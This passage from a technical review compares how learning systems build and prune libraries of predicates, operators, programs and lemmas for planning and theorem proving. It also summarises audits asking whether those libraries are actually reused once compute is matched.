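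The success signal can also contain a hidden predicate. SkillWrapper learns by comparing successes with failures, so it needs a signal that shows which attempts succeeded. A grid world can easily provide one by rejecting illegal moves. For wiping a plate, a reliable signal has to detect whether the plate is now clean, which is what a classifier for `plate_is_dirty` does. If the signal instead reported success whenever the arm finished its movement, a wipe that missed the dirt would count as a success, and SkillWrapper would learn a wiping operator that leaves the plate dirty. VisualPredicator depends on the same kind of signal, because Liang and colleagues also assume that the agent can tell whether a skill worked.

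The skills took manual work too. On SkillWrapper's one-armed robot, the wiping skill replays a movement that a person recorded by remote control, and the robot locates objects using 3D scans of them. On the two-armed robot, the researchers also built collision models of everything in the scene.

### Has the engineering gone or only moved?

One reading is that people still do the engineering, but in different places. They used to write `Open` as a predicate, and now they write it as an attribute of a door, a word in a skill's name or a test of whether a skill worked. Some of the engineering is now tuning. Athalye and colleagues set the threshold at which pix2pred stops adding predicates to 0 for the juicer, 100 for coffee and 2,000 for burgers, and they say that the search is quite sensitive to such settings. They also changed the prompt between tasks, asking for only 5 to 10 predicates per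 demonstration for coffee. Silver and colleagues' demonstrations came from a planner with hand-written abstractions, so people had already done the work that the method is meant to save.

Another way to count is to compare the learning systems with a hand-engineered planner. The planner also needs skills, a way to locate objects and a way to state goals, so it's unfair to count these against the learning systems. Learning removes the need to write most predicates, along with their classifiers and operators. In exchange, people have to provide demonstrations or practice, descriptions, success signals and prompts, much of which takes less expertise. For example, photographing yourself clearing and wiping a table requires no knowledge of PDDL.

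People can also reuse some of these inputs across tasks. TheoryCoder-2 used the same three toy domains and general instructions for all 13 of its tasks. The game descriptions are specific to each game, but they can be short. Four MiniHack levels share one ten-word sentence that tells the agent where to go, and Sokoban's description has 26 words.

BabyAI shows the limits of this argument. Its description is about 160 words long and explains how keys and doors work, while the researchers' hand-written operators take up eleven lines. Someone who knows PDDL might write the operators more quickly, but the description also helps the model write the classifiers and the transition function, which the operators don't cover.

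Demonstrations and general prompts seem to replace specialist work with something easier to provide. State encodings and skill names seem more like hand-written predicates in another form, because a person has to know which distinctions matter to choose them well. Ahmed and colleagues changed their encoding only after seeing the classifiers fail, so a new domain will probably need similar repairs.

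Some of the remaining work is also getting easier to automate. Athalye and colleagues suggest having a foundation model write the object descriptions. This looks more practical now that small vision-language models have identified objects almost perfectly in the simple scenes of the *SYMBOLIZER* tests. Better models are less likely to remove the need for robot skills or a reliable success signal, because these depend on the robot and task.

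### Measuring hours of work per domain

Success rates can't settle the argument because they don't measure how much human work each approach took. A better comparison would measure the human time each approach needs in a domain new to everyone involved.

Two groups would start with the same robot, skills and object detector, and work until they reached the same success rate on tasks they hadn't seen. One would write predicates, classifiers and operators by hand, and the other would use a learning system. The count should include time spent on failed state encodings, tuning and checking labels, since published descriptions of the final system tend to leave these out.

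The groups should repeat this in several domains, because a learning system may take a long time to set up but save time later. If F is the set-up time and c the time per domain, then the total for n domains is F + n·c. With L for learning and H for hand-engineering, learning takes less time when:

```
n > (F_L − F_H) / (c_H − c_L)      provided c_H is greater than c_L
```

As an example with invented numbers, suppose learning takes 200 more hours to set up, then 10 hours per domain compared with 30 by hand. It saves time from the eleventh domain onwards. If it takes 25 hours per domain, it saves time only from the forty-first. So "written once" is a good argument only for people who expect to work in many domains.

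The hand-engineering group should also be allowed to use a language model, since an engineer today probably would. This lowers c_H and makes it harder for a learning system to save work overall. Guan and colleagues' count of 59 messages to correct GPT-4's PDDL gives a rough idea of the work involved, although it leaves out the effort of finding the errors.

That count is closer to a measure of human effort than the main figures for the newer systems. Ahmed and colleagues measured tokens, computing time and the share of tasks solved. Yang and colleagues reported the share of problems solved, the number of plans the robot tried and the cost of the calls to GPT-5. None of these figures includes the hours people spent on encodings, skills or prompts.

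Who does the work matters as well as how long it takes. Yang and colleagues argue that starting without predicates suits untrained users better than it suits planning experts. A study of working hours could test this by giving the learning system to people who don't know PDDL and letting them choose the object types and success criteria.

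## Deciding what to keep in the library

When TheoryCoder-2 moves to a new game, it can keep its whole PDDL domain file, which works while the file holds only a few operators. An agent that learns for longer has to choose which entries to keep, because each extra entry slows the search for plans that don't use it. If an agent in the key-and-door room stores the right six moves as a sixth action, it can open the door with a single choice. But for another task that needs six ordinary moves, it must now consider 6⁶ = 46,656 sequences instead of 5⁶ = 15,625.

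### Counting tokens

One rule is to keep an abstraction if it reduces description length, the number of tokens needed to write down the library plus all past solutions written with it.

Suppose an agent has solved three tasks in the key-and-door room, each with a program of ten moves. All three programs contain the same six moves, which fetch the key and open the door:

```
open-door = turn-right forward pick-up turn-left forward toggle
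```

Storing this fragment takes six tokens. Each program can then replace the six moves with the one-token name `open-door`, so it shrinks from ten tokens to five.

| Programs | Tokens without the entry | Tokens with the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 + 15 = 21 |

If a six-token fragment is stored in the library and each call to it takes one token, the entry adds one token overall when it is used once and saves tokens from the second use. In general, if a fragment has *f* tokens and a call to it takes *c* tokens, then *n* uses save n(f − c) − f tokens. Flexible entries need more uses before they save tokens. If two of the six tokens differ from program to program, every call has to supply them, so a call takes three tokens instead of one. Two uses then only break even, and the entry saves tokens from the third.

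The token count only measures repetition. `open-door` works from only one starting tile in one room, but we can't detect this limitation from the count if all the past tasks took place in that room.

### DreamCoder

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system around this measure. DreamCoder solves tasks by writing programs, usually from a few examples of inputs and outputs, and repeats a cycle of three phases:

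1. **Solving.** It searches for a program for each training task, starting with those that a neural network rates most likely, and keeps up to five solutions per task.
2. **Abstracting.** It looks for parts that the solutions share and adds the ones that most reduce the description length, until nothing reduces it further.
3. **Training.** It trains the neural network to predict solutions from tasks. Half the practice material comes from tasks it has solved, and half from "dreams", new problems that it makes by running random programs written with the current library.

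The second phase minimises

```
−log P(library)  +  Σ over tasks of  min over rewritings r of [ −log P(task | r) − log P(r | library) ]
```

where a negative logarithm of a probability is a length in bits. If a program solves its task exactly, the term P(task | r) is 1 and adds nothing, which leaves the length of the library plus the length of each program.

Rewriting programs lets DreamCoder find shared structure that a plain text comparison would miss. For example, one program might double every number in a list and another might subtract one from every number. Each initially mixes its arithmetic with the steps for going through the list. DreamCoder rewrites both into equivalent forms that share `map`, a function that applies any other function to each item. A data structure with a million nodes represented all of the roughly 10¹⁴ possible rewritings in this example.

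New library entries can call old ones. In list processing, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest number, then the *n*th largest, and finally to sort. The sorting program has five function calls, compared with 32 in the starting language. After training on 128 text-editing tasks, DreamCoder solved 79.6% of 108 competition problems within ten minutes, up from 3.7% before training. When it learned to copy towers of toy blocks, its library included arches, staircases and bridges with adjustable sizes, which Ellis and colleagues compare to options in reinforcement learning.

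They also tested versions that stored whole solutions without looking for shared parts. The full system solved more new tasks in every domain. Each stored solution adds to the choices at each step, and few new tasks need exactly that solution. But training the full system is slow, typically taking about a day on 20 to 100 processors.

### Finding shared code faster

*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the single best entry to add to the library is NP-complete even when every program is a flat list of symbols, so no known method is fast in all cases. A practical tool has to rule out most candidates without examining them.

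Stitch, which Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, does this by building each candidate from the outside in. A candidate such as `(+ 3 ??)` has a hole that could become anything. Stitch finds every place in the programs where this partial pattern fits. Nothing built from it can save more tokens than those places contain altogether, so if Stitch has already found an entry that saves more, it drops the pattern and everything that could grow out of it. The quantity it maximises is

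```
U(entry) = cost(programs) − cost(programs rewritten with the entry) − cost(entry)
```

For the three programs in the key-and-door room, this is 30 − 15 − 6 = 9 tokens.

Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's abstraction phase, used less than a hundredth of the memory, and compressed programs about as well. Bowers and colleagues also ran it on eight collections of 250 longer programs for drawing objects and building towers. Stitch learned up to ten library entries from 80% of each collection. These entries made the remaining 20% between 2.6 and 11.6 times shorter, almost as large a reduction as on the programs it had learned from. DreamCoder found no entries for these collections, even with hours of computing and 256 GB of memory.

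Two of Stitch's rules affect whether library entries work on new tasks. It rejects any entry that is useful in only one task, a rule taken from DreamCoder. Otherwise, a fragment that occurs twice in one solution could enter the library because it saves tokens, with no sign that another task needs it. Stitch also hard-codes any argument that has always had the same value. If every key so far was yellow, it writes "yellow" into the entry, because passing the colour in each call would use more tokens. This compresses the existing solutions best, but the entry fails when a key is red.

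Stitch compares programs as written, so it can't extract a shared doubling function from `(* 2 8)` and `(* 7 2)`, and it can't find `map` by itself. Bowers and colleagues recovered many such functions by first running a small amount of DreamCoder's rewriting, using under 2% of DreamCoder's computing time.

### Names matter to a language model

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) combines Stitch with a language model. In each round, the model writes programs from a description of the task, the current library and some solved examples, and a DreamCoder-style search looks for more. Stitch then extracts the parts that the programs share. It starts from the original language each time and rewrites all the solutions, so a poor entry from an early round does not return unless it still saves tokens. DreamCoder's abstraction step would have been too slow to do this every round.

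Stitch gives its entries labels such as `fn_42`, and the language model used these badly. LILO therefore has a model read some examples of each entry in use and write a name and a description. In the text-editing tasks, `fn_42` was a pattern matching any of the five vowels, and the model named it `vowel_regex`. The table gives the average share of new tasks solved over three runs:

| Method | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
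|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, guided by task descriptions | 43.9% | 94.5% | 28.5% |
| Language model, no library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
| Language model, library without names | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Language model, library with names | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| LILO (library with names, and search) | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

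A library without names was worse than no library in all three domains. Adding names recovered part of the loss in text editing and scene questions, but none in drawing. The fairest test of the library compares LILO with the version that has the same search but no library. LILO was ahead by less than a point in two domains and by 11 points in drawing, but its drawing results had a standard deviation of 22 points between runs.

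A second experiment gives better evidence that the library entries are useful. Grand and colleagues froze each final library and ran a search that used it without a language model. The search solved 22.0%, 29.1% and 0.9% of new tasks in the three domains with the original language alone, and 64.3%, 92.6% and 41.1% with LILO's library. The compressed library was therefore very useful to this search, but much less useful to a language model that already had concepts such as "vowel" from its training.

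The names can also be wrong. The model named two polygon-drawing functions after the pen's movements instead of the shape. Because it names entries in sequence, with its earlier answers as input, it also repeated a statement about one polygon function in the description of another, where the statement was false.

### Keeping what opens up new goals

An entry can be worth keeping because it lets the agent reach goals it could not reach before, even if it saves no tokens on old solutions. Dai and colleagues built an agent on this principle. Its library contains PDDL predicates and operators, with a Python classifier for each predicate, and a component called the Curator decides what to add.

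A language model proposes the candidates. The Curator then sets test goals of two types: goals that the agent can't reach at present but might reach with the candidate, and goals that it can already reach, to check that the change breaks nothing. A standard planner makes a plan for each goal, and a separate program carries the plan out in the game and reports whether it worked. The Curator scores the candidate σ as

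```
V(σ) = q(σ) · Σ over g in W(σ) of [ p(g | M + σ) − p(g | M) ]  −  λ · c(σ)
```

Here M is the agent's current model and W(σ) is the set of blocked goals that the candidate might unlock. The bracketed term is the rise in the success rate on goal *g* when the agent adds the candidate. The factor q(σ) is the estimated chance that the candidate is valid, since its Python code may fail on real observations. The last term is the penalty for keeping it, which was 0.5 for every entry in the experiments. A candidate also needed at least three tests and had to work in at least 70% of them.

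Suppose the agent can pick up keys but can't yet open doors. A new operator `unlock` raises the success rate from 0 to 0.8 on "open the yellow door" and from 0 to 0.7 on "open the red door". With q = 0.9, its score is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.85, so the Curator keeps it. Another candidate picks up whatever is at position (4, 2). It works every time, but the agent's general `pick-up` operator already reaches the same goals. The candidate's gain is therefore zero and its score is −0.5, so the Curator discards it. The real Curator discarded an operator for position (4, 2) and kept one for getting a key before moving on.

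Before the agent starts a new level, the Curator scores the entries again on 50 situations and goals sampled from all the levels so far. An entry that looked useful in one level can lose its place if it is too specific or redundant with other entries.

Dai and colleagues tested the agent in BabyAI, with four training levels and four held back, and in a version of the game Zelda, with three training levels and two held back. The most informative comparison was with the Hoarder, a version of the agent that uses the same language model, budgets and reliability checks but keeps every reliable proposal. The table gives success on the held-back levels, with the library frozen, and the tokens each method used in training.

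| Method | New BabyAI levels | New Zelda levels | Tokens, BabyAI | Tokens, Zelda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curator | 47% | 48% | 5.1 million | 2.9 million |
| Hoarder | 3% | 6% | 5.9 million | 3.6 million |
| WorldCoder | 12% | 38% | 6.5 million | 4.1 million |
| PPO | 1% | 3% | none | none |

The gap between the first two rows comes from selection alone, because the candidates came from the same source and passed the same checks. pix2pred also failed when it kept every proposed predicate. Reliability is therefore a poor reason to keep something, since an operator can produce exactly its predicted effects and still only hinder the planner.

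WorldCoder cannot delete code and writes a separate reward function for each mission. Its BabyAI code grew from 11.2 to 24.7 KB over the four training levels and averaged 18.3 KB. The Curator's library grew from 6.7 to 9.2 KB and averaged 8.0 KB. In Zelda, the averages were 7.1 KB for WorldCoder and 4.4 KB for the Curator.

WorldCoder's 12% average in BabyAI needs some caution. Dai and colleagues describe it as 15 to 30 points behind the Curator on three of the new levels, and both methods scored below 15% on the fourth, which implies an average above 20%. PPO is also hard to compare with the other two methods, since it learned a policy from about a million steps per level, while the Curator and WorldCoder used only thousands of steps and had a language model.

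All the methods failed on one BabyAI level, where the agent has to put one object next to a second and a third next to a fourth. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the test goals. The language model proposed goals such as holding an object or unlocking a door, but never a relation between two objects. A candidate predicate for "this object is next to that one" therefore could not make any test goal achievable, so the Curator did not keep it. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the Curator succeeded at least 45% of the time on another new level that requires putting one object next to another. Part of the difficulty may be achieving two relations at once.

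The Curator can only be as good as its predictions of future goals, so anyone who builds one should check the list of test goals before trusting what it discards. The evidence is also limited to two grid worlds and three runs of each method, and Dai and colleagues call it preliminary.

### Scoring entries by their later benefit

An agent can keep an entry for a while and see whether it helps, instead of guessing future goals. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called EvoLib. Its entries are skills, such as functions or short workflows, and "insights", written lessons about common mistakes. For each task, a language model writes several solutions, each prompted with a different sample of entries from the library. The model then grades its own solutions from 0 to 1, for instance by writing tests for a program and counting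 how many pass.

EvoLib gives each entry credit in two ways. When it extracts a new skill from a solution, it compares the solutions that contain the skill with all the solutions to that task:

```
information gain         =  log(average score of solutions containing the skill)
                            − log(average score of all solutions)
```

When it uses an existing entry in a prompt, it compares solutions written with and without it:

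```
future information gain  =  log(average score with the entry in the prompt)
                            − log(average score without it)
```

Suppose two solutions written with a library entry get scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and two written without it get 0.5 and 0.3. The averages are 0.8 and 0.4, so the entry's future information gain is log(0.8/0.4) = log 2, or about 0.69. A skill's weight is its highest information gain on any task plus its average future information gain. An insight's weight is only its average future information gain. Entries with higher weights appear in more prompts.

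If all the solutions in a group score zero, the logarithm is undefined, so an implementation needs a small minimum score. Each prompt contains several entries, so a useless entry can earn credit because a good one was in the same prompt. Averaging over many tasks reduces this error, but a separate audit is needed to show whether the solution used the entry at all.

EvoLib merges entries as well as weighting them. When it extracts a new entry, it finds the most similar one of the same type and uses the language model to check whether the two can be merged. The merged entry keeps the old one's record of future gains. EvoLib never deletes entries, but one that has been replaced by a better entry gets less credit, so it appears less often over time.

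Xu and colleagues compared methods under the same token budget. The table covers two of their five benchmarks: difficult programming tasks, which the system could attempt repeatedly, and planning games, each of which it was given only once.

| Method | Programming | Planning games |
|---|---|---|
| No library | 29.7% | 62.8% |
| Stored records of past attempts | 25.0% | 39.4% |
| A single set of notes that the model keeps revising | 35.8% | 65.0% |
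| Best of several independent attempts | 37.2% | not tested |
| EvoLib | 40.8% | 72.8% |

Stored records of past attempts did worse than no memory, which fits the results for the Hoarder and for the versions of DreamCoder that kept whole solutions. On the other three benchmarks, EvoLib was at most 3.2 points ahead of the best alternative and only tied it on one. Removing the merging step or weighting all entries equally made the programming results worse, particularly with larger budgets, when the library had grown.

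EvoLib relies on a model that can grade its own work. In the planning games, the model's grades separated good solutions from bad ones almost perfectly. Its grades were much less accurate in the programming tasks, but EvoLib still scored 11 points higher than the model without a library. Xu and colleagues expect the method to work best where checking an answer is easier than finding one.

### What people choose to keep

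People also save partial solutions before they know what the next task will be. Zhao, Sansone and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people 14 patterns to build on a 10 by 10 grid (*Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving*). Participants started with five shapes and seven operations, such as adding two patterns or reflecting one. They could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" and use it in later puzzles.

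People used helpers in 21% of the steps in the first puzzle and 87% in the last. They also became more alike in what they saved. Among those who saved anything, 51% saved the finished pattern in the first seven puzzles and 79% did in the last seven. A search program that could not save patterns solved only the first six puzzles within its budget, while versions that saved each finished pattern solved all 14.

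Because each pattern in these puzzles extended an earlier one, saving finished patterns would make sense both for someone compressing past solutions and for someone who expected the next puzzle to build on the current one. Hernandez Cano and colleagues designed a second sequence to tell these explanations apart. Its 16 patterns come in groups of four. Each group shares a hidden part, which is combined with other shapes in four fixed ways, and no pattern in the group can be made from another in a few steps. Saving a finished pattern is therefore little help, while saving the hidden part helps with the whole group.

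A learner that saves only what shortens its past solutions won't save the hidden part of the first pattern in each group, because that part has occurred only once, but a learner that has noticed how the groups work can save it immediately. The researchers took the helpers that people saved most often and measured how much these would shorten the solutions to the whole sequence, including later puzzles. In the second sequence, the human helpers consistently shortened the solutions more than those of a program that compressed past solutions. They also did better than the helpers that the language model GPT-5.2 wrote, and came close to the best ones that could be chosen with hindsight.

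This is evidence that people look ahead, but other explanations remain. Combining the choices of 30 people removes individual mistakes, while the compressing program relied on a single set of choices. People may also habitually save neat-looking parts, regardless of what they expect to come next. GPT-5.2 was meant to model such habits, but its preferences may not match people's. The two papers are also probably not fully independent evidence, because the first experiment of Hernandez Cano and colleagues appears to use the same data as the study by Zhao and colleagues. Both report the same number of participants, mean age and success rate.

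Dai and colleagues tested 70 people, who had to work out how a set of flasks affected one another. At each step, participants chose a coarse, medium or fine view of the results. The medium view was detailed enough for the goals and less noisy than the fine one, and participants chose it 35% of the time in the first task and 46% in the last. The researchers' measure of usefulness for future goals predicted these choices better than competing measures. However, its typical advantage was close to zero when the researchers varied their assumptions about what participants believed at each step.

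The token count can include expected future uses. After one task with `open-door`, the agent has one use and expects *m* more. Storing the entry saves 5(1 + m) − 6 tokens, which is positive when *m* is above 0.2. An agent that sees a better than one-in-five chance of needing the same six moves once more should store them straight away, although under the original rule it would wait for a second use. Estimating *m* is difficult. Hernandez Cano and colleagues define the ideal choice as the one that saves the most on average over all the tasks that might follow, but they did not build a program that predicts those tasks.

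## Checking whether a library is reused

EvoLib can give credit to an entry that no solution used, and comparisons between whole systems can similarly overstate a library's contribution. An agent with a library may solve more tasks than one without, but the two usually differ in other ways. The agent with the library may also make more attempts, correct its mistakes more often or use more tokens on each task.

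Extra attempts alone can have a large effect. If an agent has probability *p* of solving a task in each independent attempt, and a reliable checker shows when it has succeeded, its chance of success within *k* attempts is

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 10% with one attempt and 79% with fifteen. A useless library that came with fourteen extra attempts would therefore appear to raise the success rate from 10% to 79%.

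### Four checks

Four checks separate the library's contribution from everything else:

1. **Log each use.** For every task, record which items the prompt contained, which ones the final solution called, and whether the solution was correct.
2. **Count the items that appear in two or more correct solutions.** An item in *n* + 1 solutions has *n* reuses. Several calls within one solution count once.
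3. **Run a version that cannot share items between tasks.** This agent still writes helper functions, retries and corrects itself, but starts every task with an empty library.
4. **Match total compute.** Give a simple baseline as many tokens as the full system used, including the tokens spent on building and maintaining the library.

The second check takes a few lines of code:

```
solutions_with = {}
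for task in tasks:
    if task.correct:
        for item in set(task.items_called):
            solutions_with.setdefault(item, set()).add(task.id)

reused = [i for i, ids in solutions_with.items() if len(ids) >= 2]
```

If the library comes from separate training tasks, one correct solution to a new task that uses a library item is enough to show reuse, because the item was made for a different task.

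In the third check, the two versions should differ as little as possible. For example, Ahmed and colleagues compared TheoryCoder-2 with a copy that started each game with an empty library, and Dai and colleagues changed only the Curator's selection rule. For the fourth check, the critical review *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) recommends that any claim about cost state whether it includes preparation and over how many future uses it spreads that cost.

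Published "reuse rates" usually cover only part of the first check, and they use different denominators. In *LAGO* (2026), a language agent took 78.8% to 86.4% of its options from a library instead of creating new ones. The researchers note that this figure measures how often the agent retrieved something, not whether it helped. *Skill-Pro* (2026) defines a reuse rate as the share of stored items that the agent used at least once, with separate rates for new tasks and for other language models. An agent that has 100 stored items and uses only one of them, in each of 50 tasks, has a reuse rate of 100% by *LAGO*'s definition and 1% by *Skill-Pro*'s.

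### What the logs of two systems contained

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, audited two mathematics systems that were reported to be more accurate with a library. One of them, LEGO-Prover, turns English proofs into formal proofs that the proof-checking program Isabelle can verify. One part of the system writes proofs with the help of retrieved lemmas, and another proves new lemmas and adapts old ones to make them more useful.

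LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas. In the logs of its successful attempts, only 1,233 appeared in a prompt, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. When the researchers also counted lemmas whose name appeared in two solutions, in case the model had edited the text, the count rose to six. No name appeared in three solutions.

These logs covered only the part that writes proofs, so the researchers could not tell from them whether the other part had reused lemmas to build better ones. To test this, they ran a version that kept a separate library for each problem. With 50 attempts at each of 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the full system. They suggest that LEGO-Prover improves mainly by correcting itself, since it stores lemmas that Isabelle has rejected and tries to prove them again.

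The other system, TroVE, answers questions by writing Python programs. For each question it generates 15 programs and picks the most common answer. Five of the programs may call functions from the library, five must define a new helper function, and five ignore the library.

When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran TroVE on 3,201 mathematics questions, it kept only 15 functions, in three of the seven subjects. Correct solutions reused `is_prime` twice, `is_perfect_square` once, and the other 13 functions not at all. The researchers did not count import statements such as `import math`, because a language model would write these anyway and nobody can tell whether they came from the library.

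They then blocked reuse but kept the total at 15 programs, of which eight ignored the library and seven defined a helper. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects, and the rise was statistically significant in two of them. In number theory, for example, it went from 25.8% to 29.0%. Accuracy fell slightly in geometry, where the library contained only import statements.

Blocking reuse can help partly because it frees attempts for better prompts. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, found that the model solved the most questions when prompted to write a new helper function and the fewest when prompted to use a library function. Writing a general helper may make the model reason more carefully, even if no later program calls it.

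### Equal attempts and equal compute

TroVE's accuracy was 20% in its original evaluation, compared with 12% for a baseline without a library. Sesterhenn and colleagues found that the baseline had probably called the model only once per question, while TroVE called it 15 times. In their own runs, the baseline scored 14% with one call and 24% with 15, and TroVE scored 22%.

They also found a bug that had hurt TroVE's results. Its code picked a winner from each group of five programs and then voted among the three winners, instead of voting among all 15 programs. After they fixed this, TroVE reached 25%, one point above the baseline, but the difference was not significant. Both systems made the same number of calls, but TroVE took 148 hours to run and the baseline took 84.

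LEGO-Prover had a similar advantage. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si compared it with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that asks a language model to formalise the English proof directly. The original evaluation gave both systems the same number of proof attempts, but LEGO-Prover also uses tokens on its library between attempts and needs two steps to write each proof. Using cost as a stand-in for compute, the researchers estimated that a LEGO-Prover attempt takes about six times as much compute as a Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, and 14 times as much with o3-mini.

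To match compute, they cut LEGO-Prover's attempts. With GPT-4o-mini, for instance, 100 attempts became 100 / 5.84, or about 17. The table gives the share of test problems solved, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Test problems used | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
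| GPT-4o | 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% |

LEGO-Prover is ahead with equal attempts in every row except the first, but this advantage disappears with equal compute. The first row is the most reliable because it covers the whole test set, and there LEGO-Prover is behind even with equal attempts.

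Cutting the attempts could be unfair to a library, which might need time to grow before it helps. The researchers therefore also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove roughly as much compute as LEGO-Prover used in its full run. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, Draft-Sketch-Prove matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout. They could not afford this run with o3-mini, which cost over twice what they had expected.

### Adapting an item instead of copying it

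A stored lemma might help as an example, even if the model never copies it exactly. LEGO-Prover's developers had argued that many of its lemmas work this way. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues call this soft reuse, and they measure it by asking how much of the item's text survives in the solution. They count the tokens of the item that would have to be deleted or replaced for it to fit inside the solution, and divide by the item's length. Adding tokens between the item's own is free, because a solution normally contains more than one item. This works out to

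```
distance = 1 − (most item tokens that occur in the solution in the same order)
               / (tokens in the item)
```

The key-and-door fragment `turn-right forward pick-up turn-left forward toggle` has six tokens. Here is how three later solutions compare with it:

| Later solution | Tokens that survive | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| turn-right forward forward pick-up turn-left forward toggle | 6 | 0 |
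| turn-left forward pick-up turn-right forward toggle | 4 | 0.33 |
| forward forward toggle | 3 | 0.5 |

The first solution is the stored fragment with one extra step, and the second is its mirror image. The third only involves walking to an unlocked door and opening it, yet it contains half of the fragment by chance. A distance therefore means little without a comparison group. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues used two: lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not shown to the model for that problem, and unrelated lemmas written by people.

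Lemmas in LEGO-Prover's prompt resembled single solutions more closely than lemmas in either comparison group did, so the model was adapting what it saw. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs also contained a retrieved lemma word for word. But retrieved lemmas were no more likely to resemble two different solutions than lemmas the model had never seen. LEGO-Prover was using each lemma once, as a step in solving one problem, rather than building a library it could reuse.

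Retrieval was part of the trouble. For some problems, the system retrieved no lemma that it also retrieved for another problem, so their solutions could not have reused anything, however good the library was. A log should therefore record retrieval separately from use. The measure also misses solutions that copy a lemma's structure in different words, and it favours short lemmas, since a few common tokens are easy to find.

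### Were there any opportunities for reuse?

The audits covered only two systems, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their test without sharing used 12 problems, which puts a library at a disadvantage because it offers few chances for reuse. The released LEGO-Prover code also loaded every test problem into the part that builds lemmas, and it is unclear how this affected the smaller tests.

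The most important limit is that the test sets may contain little to reuse. After reading the questions TroVE had to answer, the researchers suspected that the questions were too varied to share much, and that Python's standard libraries already covered what they did share. If so, a low reuse count could be due to the tasks, and TroVE may still be able to learn reusable functions.

To tell these apart, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues propose an artificial test set built from a known library. In the key-and-door world, for instance, we could generate 50 tasks from hidden functions such as `fetch_key` and `open_door`, and check whether the agent finds them. Hernandez Cano and colleagues used the same principle to build the puzzles with hidden shared parts that they gave to people.

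These results also come from old models. TroVE used CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters, and LEGO-Prover used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Stronger models may write more general lemmas, but they may also benefit less from a library because they can write `is_prime` again in one line.

### A lemma library that transfers

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a library that does much better on these checks. Si co-authored this paper and both audits. The system writes proofs for Lean, another proof checker, and follows a cycle like DreamCoder's. It tries to prove a set of training theorems, typically 100, from one area of mathematics, and splits the hard ones into smaller theorems. It then groups the smaller theorems by meaning, and a language model writes more general lemmas for each group. Lean has to verify a lemma before it enters the library, and when the library is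 full, the system removes the least used lemmas. After five cycles, it applies the library to new theorems.

The use counts are far higher than LEGO-Prover's:

| Area | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used on new theorems | Total uses | New theorems proved | Proved with a library lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 104 | 71 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 37 | 29 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 26 | 18 |

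All the lemmas came from training theorems, so every use on a new theorem counts as reuse. A stricter count includes only lemmas that helped with two or more new theorems. In number theory, 29 lemmas were used 37 times in total, so at most eight meet this standard. In combinatorics, at most four do. The inequality lemmas were used more often, 2.7 times each on average.

Some uses of a library may also be recall of known results. The library for number theory includes Fermat's little theorem and the fact that there are infinitely many primes, and Lean's Mathlib library already has versions of both. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues excluded import statements from TroVE's count for the same reason.

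Comparing DreamProver with and without its library gives the clearest evidence of reuse. It proved 104 of 154 inequalities with the library and 55 without. With one library-building cycle instead of five, it proved 76. Without the step that groups theorems by meaning, the library became too large to be useful, and DreamProver proved 53. Zhang and colleagues ran these comparisons only on inequalities, the area with the most reuse.

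The DreamProver paper reports that DreamProver used 48% fewer output tokens than Hilbert, an earlier system that splits theorems into parts but keeps no library. That figure leaves out the tokens used to build the libraries, which the paper lists separately. With those added for 100 training theorems in each area, the two systems used about the same total, and DreamProver proved 167 theorems to Hilbert's 122, with GPT-5.3-Codex as the main model in both. In combinatorics, where the library-building tokens were spread over only 43 new theorems, DreamProver used about 40% more tokens in total than Hilbert.

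Building the inequality library used about a third as many tokens as proving the new theorems. Giving DreamProver those extra tokens without a library would probably not raise the number of theorems it proves from 55 to 104, but nobody has tested this.

Zhang and colleagues also tried areas that Mathlib does not cover, where recall is less likely to explain the results. On 29 hard geometry problems, three language models working alone solved between zero and three, while DreamProver solved 14 to 16. But unlike DreamProver, these models did not split problems into parts, so the library may not account for all of the gain.

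### Tracing tools that robots reuse

In robotics, the stored items are often tools, pieces of code that a language model writes to control a robot. In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) traced such tools across 18 simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and inserting a key. After each attempt, the model could revise its code, tools and notes, for up to 17 rounds per task.

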